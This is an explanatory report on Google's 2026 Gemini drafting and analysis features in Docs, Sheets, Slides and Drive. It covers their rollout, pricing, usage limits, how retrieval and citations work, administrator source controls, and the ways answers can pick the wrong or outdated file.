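# Gemini drafting and analysis features in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive

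## What Google released in March 2026 and who can use it

Google Workspace is Google's set of online office apps, including Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive, Calendar and Chat. Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and the assistant built on them in the Workspace apps. On March 10, 2026, Google announced new Gemini features for four of these apps. With them, Gemini can write a first draft in Docs, set up a whole spreadsheet or complete its cells in Sheets, make a slide in Slides, and use Drive to answer questions about what a person has saved there. Gemini draws on the person's own files and emails and on the web. According to VentureBeat, Workspace had more than 3 billion monthly users and about 11 million paying business customers in early 2026. Ordinary free accounts do not include the new features.

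Users can type or speak a request to Gemini, called a prompt, in one of two places. The side panel opens next to the file or inbox. Google brought it to Gmail, Docs and Drive in 2024, after a first round of separate "Help me" buttons, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro-powered side panel launching in Gmail, Google Docs, and more*. The bottom bar, a prompt box at the foot of a document in Docs, arrived with the March 2026 features. It did not replace the side panel, The Next Web (2026) reported.

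Gemini could already draft and edit in these apps in 2025. In Docs, an earlier version of "Help me create" turned a description into a long document with images and styled text. The user could add material from a stored file by typing "@" and the file's name, as Google (2025) explained when it added seven languages that March. In Sheets, Gemini could make a pivot table (a summary that groups and totals rows of data), apply a filter or sort a column. It worked on one table at a time and showed each change for approval, according to Neowin's *You can now add dropdowns, pivot tables, and more by prompting Gemini*. By October, one prompt could produce several such edits, Android Authority reported in *Gemini can basically use Google Sheets for you now* (2025). To get a whole slide deck, the user had to make it in the separate Gemini app and export it to Slides, an option Google announced the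 same month in *Generate presentations in the Gemini app* (2025). The March 2026 features differed mainly in scope, as Gemini could now handle a complete document or spreadsheet inside the app, using material from several other apps at once.

### The features of March 10

Google announced the features to consumers in *New ways to create faster with Gemini*. Yulie Kwon Kim (2026), a vice president for Workspace products, described them for businesses in *Reimagining content creation with Gemini in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive*. Together, the posts cover the following.

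In Docs:

- "Help me create" writes a formatted first draft from a description, using the user's files, emails and chats as well as the web.
- "Help me write" revises a chosen passage or the whole document, and nobody else sees the suggested edits until the user accepts them.
- "Match writing style" suggests edits that give a document by several authors one consistent tone.
- "Match doc format" gives a new document the structure and look of an existing one.

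In Sheets:

- Gemini builds or edits an entire spreadsheet from a prompt, a task on which Google reported a 70.48% success rate in a public test, SpreadsheetBench.
- "Fill with Gemini" fills the cells of a table with text, categories, summaries or facts from the web, nine times faster than typing by Google's own measurement.
- An optimization tool looks for the best solution under a set of rules, such as the weekly staff schedule that brings in the most profit.

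In Slides:

- Gemini creates a single editable slide that matches the rest of the deck, and can turn a rough sketch or a table into an editable diagram.
- It also changes an existing slide on request, for instance to make the design plainer.

In Drive:

- "AI Overviews" puts a short answer with citations above the search results.
- "Ask Gemini in Drive" answers longer questions in a conversation about files, emails, calendar entries and chats.
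- "Projects" saves a chosen set of sources so that the user can return to it or share it.

In March, Google also said that Gemini would "soon" make a full presentation from one prompt. It released that feature at the end of June.

### Who could use them at first

The March release was a beta, a public test version. Individuals needed a subscription to Google AI Pro or Google AI Ultra, Google's paid AI plans for consumers. Businesses needed to belong to Gemini Alpha, a program that lets Workspace customers test AI features before general release. The features were available only in English. Those in Docs, Sheets and Slides worked worldwide, but the Drive features worked only in the United States.

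VentureBeat reported that the Gemini Alpha program was off by default and that an administrator had to switch it on in the control panel that manages the organization's accounts. The organization also needed a supported subscription, such as Business Standard, and one of Google's AI add-ons, according to the same report. Employees whose company had not met both requirements would not have seen the new tools, even if the company paid for Workspace.

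Google's announcement came a day after a similar one from Microsoft. On March 9, Microsoft presented Copilot Cowork, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on the user's behalf) for Microsoft 365, the rival suite that includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint. ITPro's *Google Workspace just got a huge Gemini update* described Microsoft's upgrade as based on Claude Cowork, a product of the AI company Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, both companies are working toward an assistant that plans a piece of work, collects what it needs from different files and delivers finished material, but Microsoft combines models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, while Google relies on its own.

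Microsoft presented Copilot Cowork as a tool for the whole suite, while Google's features each stayed in their own app, so a user who wanted Gemini to build a spreadsheet had to open Sheets first. Google narrowed that gap in September. VentureBeat's comparison does not show which assistant works better, because it is based on the two companies' announcements rather than a test of the products.

### From beta to general release

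Google took the features out of beta in stages. It released single editable slides first, on April 1, 2026. The largest group followed on April 22, during Google's Cloud Next conference. Google's *Weekly Recap* (2026) for that week lists the Docs features, the spreadsheet builder, Fill with Gemini, Ask Gemini in Drive, AI Overviews in Drive and Workspace Intelligence, the system that searches a user's Workspace data to give Gemini context.

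Google called this stage "general availability", but access was still limited. When Google released the spreadsheet builder that April, it worked only in the United States and only in English. The Docs features also started in English, with seven more languages to come, according to Google's Docs post of April 22, 2026. Workspace organizations choose between Rapid Release and the slower Scheduled Release, and those on the slower schedule had to wait until early May for the Drive features, according to Chrome Unboxed. People without a paid plan did not get any of the features. In *Google's big Gemini-powered Workspace upgrades are out of beta* (2026), Android Authority hoped that some of the tools would reach free users later, but was not certain they would.

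Other languages arrived over the following months, at a different pace in each app:

- Drive was the quickest. In *Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available* (2026) Google promised 28 languages besides English, and Chrome Unboxed gave early to mid-May as the start date.
- The spreadsheet builder gained 28 languages on June 18, with Google's *Expanded language support for building and editing spreadsheets with Gemini* (2026).
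- Fill with Gemini went from 8 languages to 19 on July 7, with Google's *Fill with Gemini in Sheets now available in 11 additional languages* (2026).
- The Docs features made the same step from 8 to 19 in mid-July 2026, when Google added languages such as Mandarin, Polish and Turkish.

The result was uneven. After the July additions, Google supported Arabic, Thai and Ukrainian for building a spreadsheet but not for drafting a document.

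In June, Google also let users attach particular email threads to a conversation in Ask Gemini in Drive and base the answers on them (Google, *Gmail as a source in Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available*, 2026). Before then, users could attach only files and folders.

Google made its tool for generating full presentations generally available on June 30, 2026. The user describes the presentation in the Slides side panel, attaches files for content and, optionally, adds an existing deck as a model for the style. Gemini may ask follow-up questions, and the user can edit or approve an outline before Gemini makes any slides. Google had tested the tool with AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, Gemini Alpha businesses, and members of Workspace Experiments, which it describes as a "trusted tester program" for people with personal accounts. In August, the tool still worked only in English and on desktop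 computers.

Gemini reached the phone apps at different times. Google added it to the Docs app on Android in June 2025 (Google, 2025) and on iOS a month later (Google, 2025). That version summarized documents and answered questions about them. *Ask Gemini in Drive now available on mobile* (Google, 2026), dated June 30, announced Ask Gemini in Drive for Android and iOS. Sheets came last, with Gemini arriving in its Android app in September and its iOS app in October, according to Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Google's weekly summaries. Google promoted the Sheets version for analyzing and understanding data on the go, a narrower use than building a spreadsheet from scratch.

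Docs Live lets people draft a document on a phone by talking with Gemini. Li (2026) reported in *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live* that the rollout began in the first week of September. Eligible Workspace customers got it on Android and iOS in October, according to Releasebot.

### The September upgrade

Before September 2026, what Gemini could do depended on which app a person was using. Google announced the change on September 9 in *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026). 9to5Google explained in *Google upgrades all Gemini side panels in Workspace* that each panel would now have the same features. Someone reading an email thread about a project can ask the Gmail side panel for a tracker in a new spreadsheet, which Gemini builds in the background and saves to Drive. A person in Docs can ask for a slide deck based on the open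 proposal, or have Gemini email the document to the sales team for feedback.

Besides making files, the upgraded Gemini can, from any supported app, find a free time and schedule a meeting, add a reminder to Google Tasks, or research a question across folders and the web and write a report with its sources. Before it sends an email or books a meeting, it shows a preview that the user can edit and must confirm.

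Google and 9to5Google both list Gmail, Drive, Docs, Slides and Chat as the places where the upgrade works. Neither lists Sheets, so the word "all" in the headline needs qualification, although Gemini can create spreadsheets from the other apps. The upgrade launched in English only. Google limits the scheduling function to AI Ultra and business plans, so AI Pro subscribers do not get it.

Google kept adding features to the individual apps through the autumn. According to Releasebot, a September update let people base a prompt in Docs on a collection of sources from Gemini Notebook, Google's research tool. Another update connected Gemini in Workspace to outside business services, including Salesforce, HubSpot and Asana. At the end of October, Gemini in Slides became able to edit many slides or a whole presentation with one prompt. Fill with Gemini began listing its web sources inside each cell.

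### Plans and prices

By the end of 2026, most of the features came with Google AI Pro and Ultra for individuals, and with the Standard and Plus versions of Google's Business and Enterprise plans for companies. Business Starter, the cheapest business plan, does not include most of them. Schools can get the features through the Google AI Pro for Education add-on, and the Docs features also come with the Education Plus plan. Tools such as the Docs drafting features and Ask Gemini in Drive also require the user to have the Workspace "smart features" setting switched on.

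AI Pro costs $20 a month. In May 2026, Google cut the price of the top version of Ultra from $250 to $200 a month without removing any features, according to PhoneArena's *Google just shook up its AI plans*. TechCabal's *Google's new AI subscription plans explained* lists a second version of Ultra at $100 a month. AI Pro is enough for nearly all of the tools in Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive.

iFeelTech's *Google Slides Review* lists Business Standard at $14 per user per month and Business Plus at $22 with annual billing, or $16.80 and $26.40 with monthly billing. Business Starter costs $7 with annual billing, so a small company on that plan would pay roughly twice as much to get Gemini in these apps. The review is undated, so buyers should check its figures against Google's quote. Enterprise prices are negotiated.

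Companies can also buy AI Expanded Access, an add-on that raises the usage limits. Google introduced it in February 2026 for customers on the Standard and Plus plans. An administrator assigns it to particular people, so a company can buy it for only its heaviest users. Google does not publish a single price. According to its product page, *AI Expanded Access*, the cost depends on the customer's currency and subscription length.

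### Usage limits

During the spring launch, Google gave Workspace customers "promotional access", which temporarily raised their limits. It lasted through July 15, 2026 for the spreadsheet builder and the two matching tools in Docs. The table shows the per-user limits listed in Google's *About AI usage limits* at the start of December.

| Feature | Business Starter | Business and Enterprise Standard and Plus | With AI Expanded Access |
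|---|---|---|---|
| Docs: match writing style or document format | No access | 30 a month | 150 a month |
| Sheets: build and edit spreadsheets | No access | 100 a month | 500 a month |
| Sheets: AI function | No access | 5,000 cells a month | 25,000 cells a month |
| Drive: organize files | No access | 30 a month | 150 a month |
| Slides and Vids: images with Nano Banana Pro | 5 a month | 30 a month | 300 a month |
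| Slides: generate presentations | Promotional access until December 1, 2026 | Promotional access until December 1, 2026 | Promotional access until December 1, 2026 |

(Vids is Google's video app, and Nano Banana Pro is one of its image models.)

Google can change these limits quickly. In an older version of the table, the limit for the Docs matching tools was 5 uses a month, or 25 with the add-on. Google has since raised those limits to 30 and 150.

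Google counts a "use" differently in each app. In Docs, one prompt counts once, even if it asks Gemini to match both a style and a format. In Sheets, each prompt to the spreadsheet builder counts once, and so does each cell that uses the AI function, a formula that sends a prompt to Gemini and puts the answer in the cell. Copying that formula down 500 rows therefore uses 500 of the month's 5,000 uses. Simple questions in Sheets, such as how a formula works, don't count, but a request that makes Gemini build a sheet or run an analysis in several steps typically does.

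Writing "try again" after a poor answer counts as another use if Gemini responds, as does any other retry. A monthly allowance of 100 spreadsheet prompts may therefore yield far fewer than 100 finished spreadsheets. Unused prompts do not carry over, and colleagues cannot share them. Monthly limits reset at midnight Pacific Time on the first day of the month.

Images that a person generates or edits in Slides count toward the image allowance, including slides that Gemini produces as pictures. Editable slides do not count. After the allowance runs out, Gemini uses an older image model.

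Google counts usage differently for individual subscribers. According to Google's *Usage limits in Nano Banana*, an AI Pro account has 500 uses a month in total across Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Slides and the video-call app Meet. A use is either a request to Gemini or a suggestion from Gemini that the user accepts; ignored suggestions don't count. After 500 uses, Gemini stops taking prompts in those apps until the next month.

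The remaining uncertainty is the usage limit for full presentations. When Google released the tool in June, it promised higher limits "through at least August 1" and an ordinary limit for each user after that. It later moved the end date to December 1. On December 2, the limits page still showed the expired date and gave no new limit, nor was there one in Google's weekly summary of November 27. Google has said that AI Expanded Access will bring a higher allowance once the promotion ends, but not how large the ordinary one will be, so a company considering the add-on for its presentations has no figure on which to base its decision.

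## How Gemini finds information in files, emails and the web

Nearly every feature in the March release depends on Gemini finding the right material before it writes. A language model is trained mainly on public text, so it has no record of what a homeowners association discussed in January. Other software has to find the minutes of that meeting and give them to the model along with the user's request, so that the answer draws on them and not only on the model's training. Engineers call this use of retrieved documents grounding. According to Google's *Privacy, Security, Data Governance, & Compliance White Paper* (2025), Gemini retrieves relevant content that the user has permission to open, passes it to the model with the prompt, and returns a response based on both.

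When Google announced the Docs features in March, it gave the example of a user asking Gemini to draft a neighborhood association's newsletter from "the meeting minutes from my January HOA [homeowners association] meeting" and "the list of upcoming events". The prompt contains no file names, so Gemini has to work out which documents the user means. Google says the result is a customized first draft that draws on the user's relevant files.

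*Workspace Intelligence*, an undated Google white paper, explains how Gemini finds information using the search system of the same name. Google announced that system in April, so the March beta may have worked differently in places. The paper is partly sales material. It describes the stages in general terms and gives no figures for how well they work.

### From prompt to draft

Gemini first turns the prompt into searches. Google describes a "query understanding layer" that interprets the request and plans whether to look in the Workspace apps, in outside services connected to them, or on the web. The newsletter would probably need at least two searches, one for the minutes and one for the events. The prompt doesn't specify the year of the meeting or where the events are listed. They could be in a document, a spreadsheet, a calendar or an email from the summer picnic's organizer.

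The searches match meaning as well as exact words, which is why Kim called the method behind Drive's AI Overviews "semantic search". In Google's example, a search for "Q3 revenue projections" finds a file titled "Fall Financial Estimates". The system does this with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Google computes the embeddings of stored content in the background, so there is less to do when a prompt arrives.

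Google does not explain in the white paper how the system compares two embeddings. The usual measure in such systems is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the search and d is the embedding of a stored text. To get q · d, the computer multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors, keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. A file called "Board notes, Jan 14" could score well on a search for "HOA meeting minutes" even though they share no words.

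Many such systems also split long documents into passages and compute an embedding for each one, because a single embedding for a 20-page file mixes its topics together. Google does not say in the white paper whether Gemini searches whole files or passages.

Besides using embeddings to find files, Google maintains what it calls an enterprise knowledge graph, a map of the connections within an organization's data. The system also tracks recent activity. A user who has just left a video call can ask for an email "based on the meeting I just had", and the system looks up the calendar event, the attendees and the notes. Gemini might find the January minutes similarly, starting from the meeting's calendar entry.

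The system then ranks the emails, documents and chats it has found in a single list, giving extra weight to files the user has worked with recently. In Google's example, a user asks for "the latest project matrix" and several files fit the description. If the user was reading one of them five minutes earlier and discussing it in a chat, that file ranks higher. If the first searches do not find enough, the system can run more.

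Google acknowledges that Gemini cannot read everything. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and more text takes longer. Google aims for a response within a few seconds, so the system scores and compresses the material and gives the model only what ranks highest. This matters little for a newsletter that needs two documents, but more for a question such as "What has the board decided about parking since 2019?" The answer may be spread over dozens of files, and one missing set of minutes could change it.

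If a request requires outside facts, such as the date of a town festival for the newsletter, Gemini also runs a live Google search using only the relevant part of the prompt.

Next, the model writes the draft from the prompt and the selected text. Language models produce text one small piece at a time, and in general nothing in that process forces each sentence to come from the supplied documents. Retrieval makes correct sentences more likely because it gives the model the relevant facts, but the model can still fill gaps with plausible text that the documents don't support.

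Finally, Gemini shows its sources. In Docs and most other apps, the user clicks "Sources" below the response to see a list of the files that contributed to it. In Drive, small numbers at the ends of sentences link to the files. Google's help pages don't explain how Gemini attaches these citations. In some systems, the model writes the citation markers along with the text, while other systems compare each finished sentence with the sources. Both methods can attach the wrong source. Google warns that Gemini may leave out a source it used, cite a document it did not directly use for a particular piece of information, or make up a source.

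### Where the newsletter can go wrong

Gemini could pick the wrong file when several are alike. An association that keeps its minutes for years will have several sets from January, with the same headings, many of the same names and similar business. Their embeddings will be very similar, so the system needs other information, such as the date, to tell them apart. Giving weight to recent activity should move this January's minutes up the ranking if the user has just opened them, but it may move last year's up instead if the user has just opened those to check an old decision.

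Gemini could also find an outdated version of the right document. Suppose the events list in Drive puts the spring cleanup on March 7, and a later email moves it to March 14. Both are relevant, and Google does not explain in the white paper how the system resolves conflicts between sources. If the newsletter gives the old date, its citation will lead to a real file that contains that date, so a user who checks only the citation will not notice the error.

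Gemini may miss a source that is outside the locations it searches or that the user has no permission to open. For example, it may miss meeting minutes that the secretary sent only by email if the user has switched off Gmail as a search location, or minutes in a neighbor's Drive that the user can't access. When the sources exceed the context window, Gemini may base its response on only part of them, according to Google.

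Google's privacy guide for organizations describes a further restriction on business and school accounts. If people outside the organization can open a document, or someone outside created it, Gemini by default reads only that document and does not search the organization's Drive or Gmail. The user can change this in the search settings. A board member who starts the newsletter in a document that anyone with the link can open may therefore get a draft with little detail, even though the minutes are in Drive.

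The last problem is that Gemini may write a sentence that no source supports. For example, if the minutes record that the board wants a cleanup in spring but give no date, Gemini may add one. This is easier to catch than an outdated version because the date will not appear in the cited file, but the user still has to open the file to check.

Naming the files in the prompt or adding them as sources makes the first two errors less likely. Gemini can still invent a date, and the user has to know which files matter, even though Google wants Gemini to work that out.

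### From chosen files to automatic search

In 2025, the earlier version of "Help me create" used only the stored files that the user named with "@" and could not search the web, according to Google. For the newsletter, the user would have had to name both the minutes and the events list. In October 2025, Google made this easier for documents that already linked to other files by letting the user select those files in the Docs side panel instead of remembering and adding each one (Google, 2025).

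The March 2026 release let users describe the material they wanted without naming it. According to Google's consumer announcement, Gemini could pull information from files, emails and the web "when you select your sources". Gemini then found the relevant details in those sources.

Workspace Intelligence searches Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive without the user having to specify a source. According to Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026), people would no longer need to supply context with every prompt. Kim (2026), in *10 more announcements from Google Workspace at Cloud Next '26*, described it as covering a person's apps, active projects and collaborators, as well as the organization's knowledge. Curtis (2026), in *Spend less time prompting*, added that it also infers a person's role, writing voice and formatting preferences from past work. For the newsletter,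 Gemini could then match the tone of earlier issues without the user mentioning them.

9to5Google's *Google announces 'Workspace Intelligence' and TPU 8t + 8i chips* (2026) notes that Workspace Intelligence, which is not a separate app, works in the background without users having to know it exists. The article called Google's decision to brand it "an interesting one", since Google could have presented it as an extension of Gemini.

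The April announcement listed only plans for organizations, including Business Starter. By September, Google was also using Workspace Intelligence in features for personal AI Pro and Ultra accounts. Daley (2026), in *Less switching, more flow*, wrote that Gemini gathers context "depending on which sources you select (or your admin has enabled)", so users can still narrow the search, and the main change is to the default.

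In Docs, Gmail and Slides, the side panel has separate switches for searching Drive, Gmail, Chat and the web. Some are on by default. Google notes two limits on this control:

- Gemini can still refer to sources from earlier in the same conversation. To exclude one completely, the user has to start a new conversation and change the settings there.
- Gemini searches only the selected sources, but it may use activity from other Workspace apps to decide which results matter most. Switching off Chat stops Gemini from searching the messages, but chat activity may still influence the ranking.

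If the user adds only the minutes and the events list, Gemini is unlikely to use last year's minutes by mistake, but it is also unlikely to find the email that moved the cleanup. If it can search all of Drive and Gmail, it can find that email, along with every old draft and superseded list. Adding the files by hand is probably safer for a short newsletter with two known sources, while automatic search is more useful when the user does not know where the information is.

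### The administrator's switches

In a company or school, an administrator can decide which sources Gemini may search. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* lists four switches: Gmail, Drive and Docs, Calendar, and Chat. The Drive and Docs switch also covers Sheets, Slides, PDFs and images. All four are on by default. An administrator can set them for the whole organization or for one department, and changes can take up to 48 hours to apply.

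Turning off a source stops Gemini from searching it but does not stop Gemini from reading everything in it. There are two exceptions:

- Gemini can still use a particular file, email or chat message that the user refers to in a prompt.
- Gemini can still use whatever the user has open. If Drive and Docs is off and someone opens a document and asks about it in the side panel, Gemini reads that document.

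Suppose the neighborhood association has its own Workspace account and its administrator has turned off Drive and Docs. The original newsletter prompt would not work as intended because Gemini could not search for the minutes. Gemini could still use them if the user added them as a source, or opened them and asked for a newsletter in the side panel. To keep Gemini out of a confidential file entirely, an administrator needs other controls, such as encryption.

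Turning off a source can also disable features:

- Without Gmail, users may lose AI Overviews in Gmail search and AI Inbox, which highlights urgent messages.
- Without Calendar, Gemini may be unable to read calendars or schedule events from other apps.
- Without Drive and Docs, saved projects in Drive may no longer be available.

Google recommends leaving every source on. It also reserves the right to require a source for a feature that now only benefits from it, so an organization that turns off Gmail could lose more functionality next year than it would today.

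The switches apply only to Gemini inside the Workspace apps. The separate Gemini app and Gemini Notebook have their own settings. Employees can turn off the Workspace "smart features", which disables all of Gemini in Workspace for them, even if the administrator has turned on every source.

In schools, students under 18 cannot use Workspace Intelligence, but it can search files they have shared with an adult who uses it. A teacher's request to Gemini may therefore draw on an essay that a student has shared with the teacher.

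### AI Overviews in Drive

People searching in Drive often want just an answer, rather than material for a draft as in Docs. A member of the association who needs the date of the cleanup can type the question into Drive's search bar and may get the answer above the list of files.

According to Google's *Search & retrieve your files in Drive with Gemini*, users can find a file by describing it in the search bar, for instance as the PDF that Josh emailed last week about the marketing strategy. They can also ask about the contents of their files, such as "What is the Q3 marketing budget?", and an AI Overview may appear in response.

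The user can choose which sources the AI Overview searches by ticking boxes for Drive files, Gmail attachments and links, Chat uploads and links, and Calendar attachments and links. These choices do not affect ordinary Drive search. The labels cover files, attachments and links, but don't mention the text of messages. If the secretary announced a new cleanup date in the body of an email, an AI Overview could miss it and give the old date from the events list. Ask Gemini in Drive is better for such a question because it can draw on emails as well as attached files.

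Google began adding AI Overviews to the Drive apps for Android and iOS on June 26 (Google, *AI Overviews in Drive now available on mobile*, 2026). The feature is on by default in organizations that have Gemini enabled in Drive.

### Ask Gemini in Drive

Clicking "Ask Gemini" in an overview opens a full-screen conversation and carries over the search and its source files. The user can then ask follow-up questions, such as what else the board decided about the cleanup. Google's examples include comparing several catering proposals for a wedding and preparing questions for a tax adviser from a set of tax files.

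By default, Gemini can search Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar in a new conversation, but not the web. Google's *Use Gemini in Drive for research & analysis* explains how to change this. A user would need to turn on web search before asking a question that combines private and public information, such as how an association's insurance quotes compare with typical local prices.

The user can also add specific files, folders or emails as sources, and can untick a source to leave it out without removing it. Gemini may suggest more files, but it uses them as sources only after the user adds them.

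According to Google, Gemini consults added files first, but it can still use other sources. To get an answer based only on the January minutes, the user also needs to turn off "Let Gemini search for sources", which lets Gemini search the rest of Workspace. Otherwise an answer that seems to come from the minutes may include details from an old email.

Citations here are more precise than the list of sources under a Docs response. Each number is attached to a specific sentence, and tapping it shows the source file. This makes an answer quicker to check, although the user may still have to find the relevant line in a long document.

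### Saved projects

A project lets the user hold several conversations about the same files. The board might keep its minutes, budget and events list in one project and use it for each issue of the newsletter. Creating a project does not move the files or change who can open them, and Google states that Gemini does not copy them. When someone corrects the minutes file, the project should therefore include the correction. If the correction is only in a separate email, however, the minutes in the project will still be outdated.

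According to Google's *Share your Gemini sources using Drive projects*, the owner of a Drive project shares only its list of sources, and each colleague starts with an empty conversation. Editors can add and remove sources for everyone, while viewers can only turn existing sources on or off for themselves. The owner can also set a date when a person's access ends.

People in the same project may not be working from the same information. Gemini uses a file in a conversation only if the person asking already has permission to open it. If the secretary adds an email to the project, other editors can see how many emails the secretary has added, but not their subjects or contents, and Gemini uses those emails only to answer the secretary. Gemini could therefore tell the secretary that the cleanup is on March 14, based on the email, but tell the newsletter's editor that it is on March 7. An association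 that relies on a shared project can avoid this by putting such changes in a file that everyone can open.

Google's help pages conflict on whether users can open projects on a phone. The page on sharing says users can rename and share a project in the mobile app but cannot open it. The page on research in Drive gives instructions for opening a project on a phone and continuing a conversation, where the sources are view-only. Neither page has a date. According to both, some tasks require a computer. Users can create projects only on the web, and they cannot change a project's sources on a phone.

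### How accurate the answers are

Google's documents on these features warn of errors but give no error rates. To protect confidential data, Google tests retrieval with automated evaluations that use AI systems as assessors and synthetic (artificially generated) test data. Artificial files may be tidier than those in a real Drive, where several files can have the same name. The white paper does not include the test results, so readers cannot tell how often Gemini would find the right file in such a Drive.

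Press coverage from the launch does not establish how accurate the features are. *Google Drive just got AI Overviews*, in Tom's Guide, describes a hands-on test of several of the March features, which included using Gemini to make a social media calendar in Sheets and slides from launch notes. For Drive, the article suggests asking about the agreed budget for a 2027 rebrand and explains that Gemini can scan documents, spreadsheets and PDFs for the answer, but it does not report whether Gemini answered such a question correctly.

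A useful test would score the search and the writing separately, because they fail for different reasons. A tester could ask Gemini questions with known answers, plus some that the files answer inconsistently or not at all, and record whether it found the right file and whether that file supported each sentence of its answer. An organization can do this on a small scale with its own documents before it relies on Gemini's answers.

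### Which models run the features

VentureBeat published the most detailed list of models at the March launch. It reported that the Gemini 3 family handled text, with Gemini 3 Flash for fast summaries and Gemini 3 Deep Think for harder reasoning. The list also included Nano Banana 2, an image model, for layouts and diagrams in Slides, Veo for video, and Lyria 3 for music. Sheets used OR-Tools, a collection of conventional software rather than a language model, for optimization problems.

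Google's two announcement posts confirm only part of this. The business post credits OR-Tools and research from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, for the optimization tool. Neither post names the Gemini version behind any feature. Tom's Guide also named Nano Banana 2 for Slides, which gives that claim some support.

Other items on the list are harder to connect to the release. VentureBeat described Deep Think as suited to science, research and engineering, but gave no example of a request in Docs or Drive that would use it. Veo and Lyria 3 make video and music, which were not among the March features in Docs, Sheets, Slides or Drive. The list may include models that Google offered at the time but did not use in these four apps.

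The new features may not have used Google's newest model. SiliconANGLE's *Google enhances Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive with deeper Gemini integration* (2026) mentioned Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, as Google's latest major update, but did not report that the features ran on it.

Google's later documents are no more specific. The white paper on Workspace Intelligence mentions small "routing" models that help quickly choose what to retrieve, and a larger Gemini model that writes the response. Google's privacy guide, updated on October 6, 2026, says Gemini uses "a collection of models", wording that lets Google replace a model without changing the page. VentureBeat's list therefore describes March 2026 and may not match the models in use in December. Because the models can change, it also helps to date any test of Gemini on one's own files and repeat it from time to time.

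## Drafting and editing documents in Docs

Docs has four tools for turning the material Gemini finds into a document. Writers usually start with "Help me create".

### Help me create

With "Help me create", Gemini writes and formats a document from the user's description. The user can also add source files, a document whose format Gemini should copy, and another whose style it should imitate. In Kim's example, a user asks for a marketing campaign plan based on past campaigns that did well. Gemini structures the plan and adds smart chips, which are interactive links to items such as people, files and dates.

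Google advises users in its help pages to write prompts in full sentences, describe the audience and refine the result with follow-up prompts. One sample prompt asks for instructions for a babysitter, including schedules, allergies, each child's favorite toys and emergency contacts, but doesn't supply any of those details. If no file or email mentions the allergies, Gemini can only leave a gap or make something up, so a parent should check the allergy line first.

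The last required step in Google's instructions is to click "Submit". The instructions include no approval step before the draft appears, and opening the list of sources afterward is optional. A neatly formatted draft can therefore look finished before anyone has checked it.

The earlier version of the tool did not keep the layout or style of the files it drew on, according to Android Central's *Google Docs is tapping into Gemini to whip up formatted documents*. Users who wanted a company report to look like the last one had to format it themselves.

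### Help me write

"Help me write" needs existing text and an instruction. To revise a whole document, the user types a request, such as Google's example "make this doc more professional while keeping the tone energetic". To revise one passage, the user highlights it, clicks "Refine" and writes a prompt or picks a suggested one, as 9to5Google's *Google Docs upgrades now let you co-edit with Gemini* explained. The tool can also change the layout, and TechRepublic's *10 Gemini Tricks to Try in Google Docs* suggests asking it to turn a bulleted to-do list into a three-column table.

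Gemini returns its edits as tracked changes, which mark the words it would delete and insert. Only the person who requested the edits can see them, whereas collaborators can see ordinary suggestions in Docs. The document stays the same until that person accepts the edits. This lets someone try out a rewrite without confusing colleagues, but colleagues cannot point out a mistake until it is already in the document.

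Users need to check the facts in these edits as well as the wording. Kim wrote that the tool can "add fresh insights", so an edit may contain a new claim. In Kim's example, the user asks Gemini to strengthen the campaign plan so it stands out to the company's leaders. If Gemini then adds that last year's campaign was the company's most successful, the user has to check that claim before accepting the sentence.

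### Match writing style

"Match writing style" makes the style of a document written by several people more consistent. The user clicks once, without writing a prompt, and Gemini suggests edits for the user to review.

When a document has several authors, whoever accepts Gemini's edits decides the wording for all of them. For example, if an engineer writes that a repair "should" last through the winter and the surrounding sections sound more confident, Gemini might suggest "will", which reads more smoothly but is a stronger claim than the engineer meant. It is safer to show the authors the edited version before it goes out.

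The user can also give Gemini a document whose style it should imitate. In the bottom bar, the user opens "Tools", selects "Writing style" and picks a file from Drive. According to Google, Gemini can match the file's tone, sentence structure and vocabulary level. It then shows a short summary of the style, such as "Formal, objective, and direct. Concise phrasing but avoid acronyms." The user confirms the summary or chooses a different file. Google's instructions do not include a way to correct the summary.

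They also do not explain whether Gemini relies only on the summary or keeps consulting the file as it writes. This could make a large difference, because Google's sample summary fits the writing of thousands of people and contains nothing about a writer's jokes, favorite words or habit of starting with a story.

### Match doc format

According to Google, more than a third of new Docs start as copies of existing ones. Someone who copies last month's report gets the right layout but has to replace all the text. Engadget's *Google brings Gemini-powered content creation tools to Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive* explained that "Match doc format" is meant to reduce this manual work.

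With the new tool, the user opens an empty tab in a document, selects "Match doc format" above the bottom bar, picks a reference file and describes the new document. Gemini writes it with the same fonts, colors, and kinds of headings and table columns as the reference. Because the instructions call for an empty tab, the tool is better suited to creating documents than to reformatting existing ones.

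The user should check that the reference report's structure suits the new project. If the report has a section on quarterly travel costs and the new project involves no travel, Gemini may fill that section anyway.

### From booking emails to an itinerary

One of Google's launch examples combines several of these steps. A traveler has a favorite itinerary template and an upcoming trip to Nashville, with the flight, hotel and rental car details in separate emails. Google did not publish a full prompt for this example, but its help pages suggest the following steps:

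1. Open an empty document, select "Match doc format" and add the itinerary template.
2. Open "Sources" and make sure that Gmail is on.
3. Enter a prompt, for instance: "Fill in this itinerary for my May trip to Nashville, using my flight, hotel and rental car emails."
4. Press Enter, then open the list of sources under the result.

Giving the month in the prompt helps if the inbox also contains bookings from an earlier visit. Gemini should return an itinerary with the template's headings and columns, and with the new trip's details in the cells. Most of those details have one correct value, so they are easy to check:

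| Entry | What could be wrong | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flight times | The airline changed them after sending the first confirmation | The airline's latest email or its app |
| Arrival in Nashville | Gemini mixed up time zones; Nashville is on Central Time | The ticket, which gives local times |
| Hotel | The traveler canceled one booking and made another | The most recent confirmation |
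| Rental car | The pickup desk is outside the airport or closes before the flight lands | The rental company's email |
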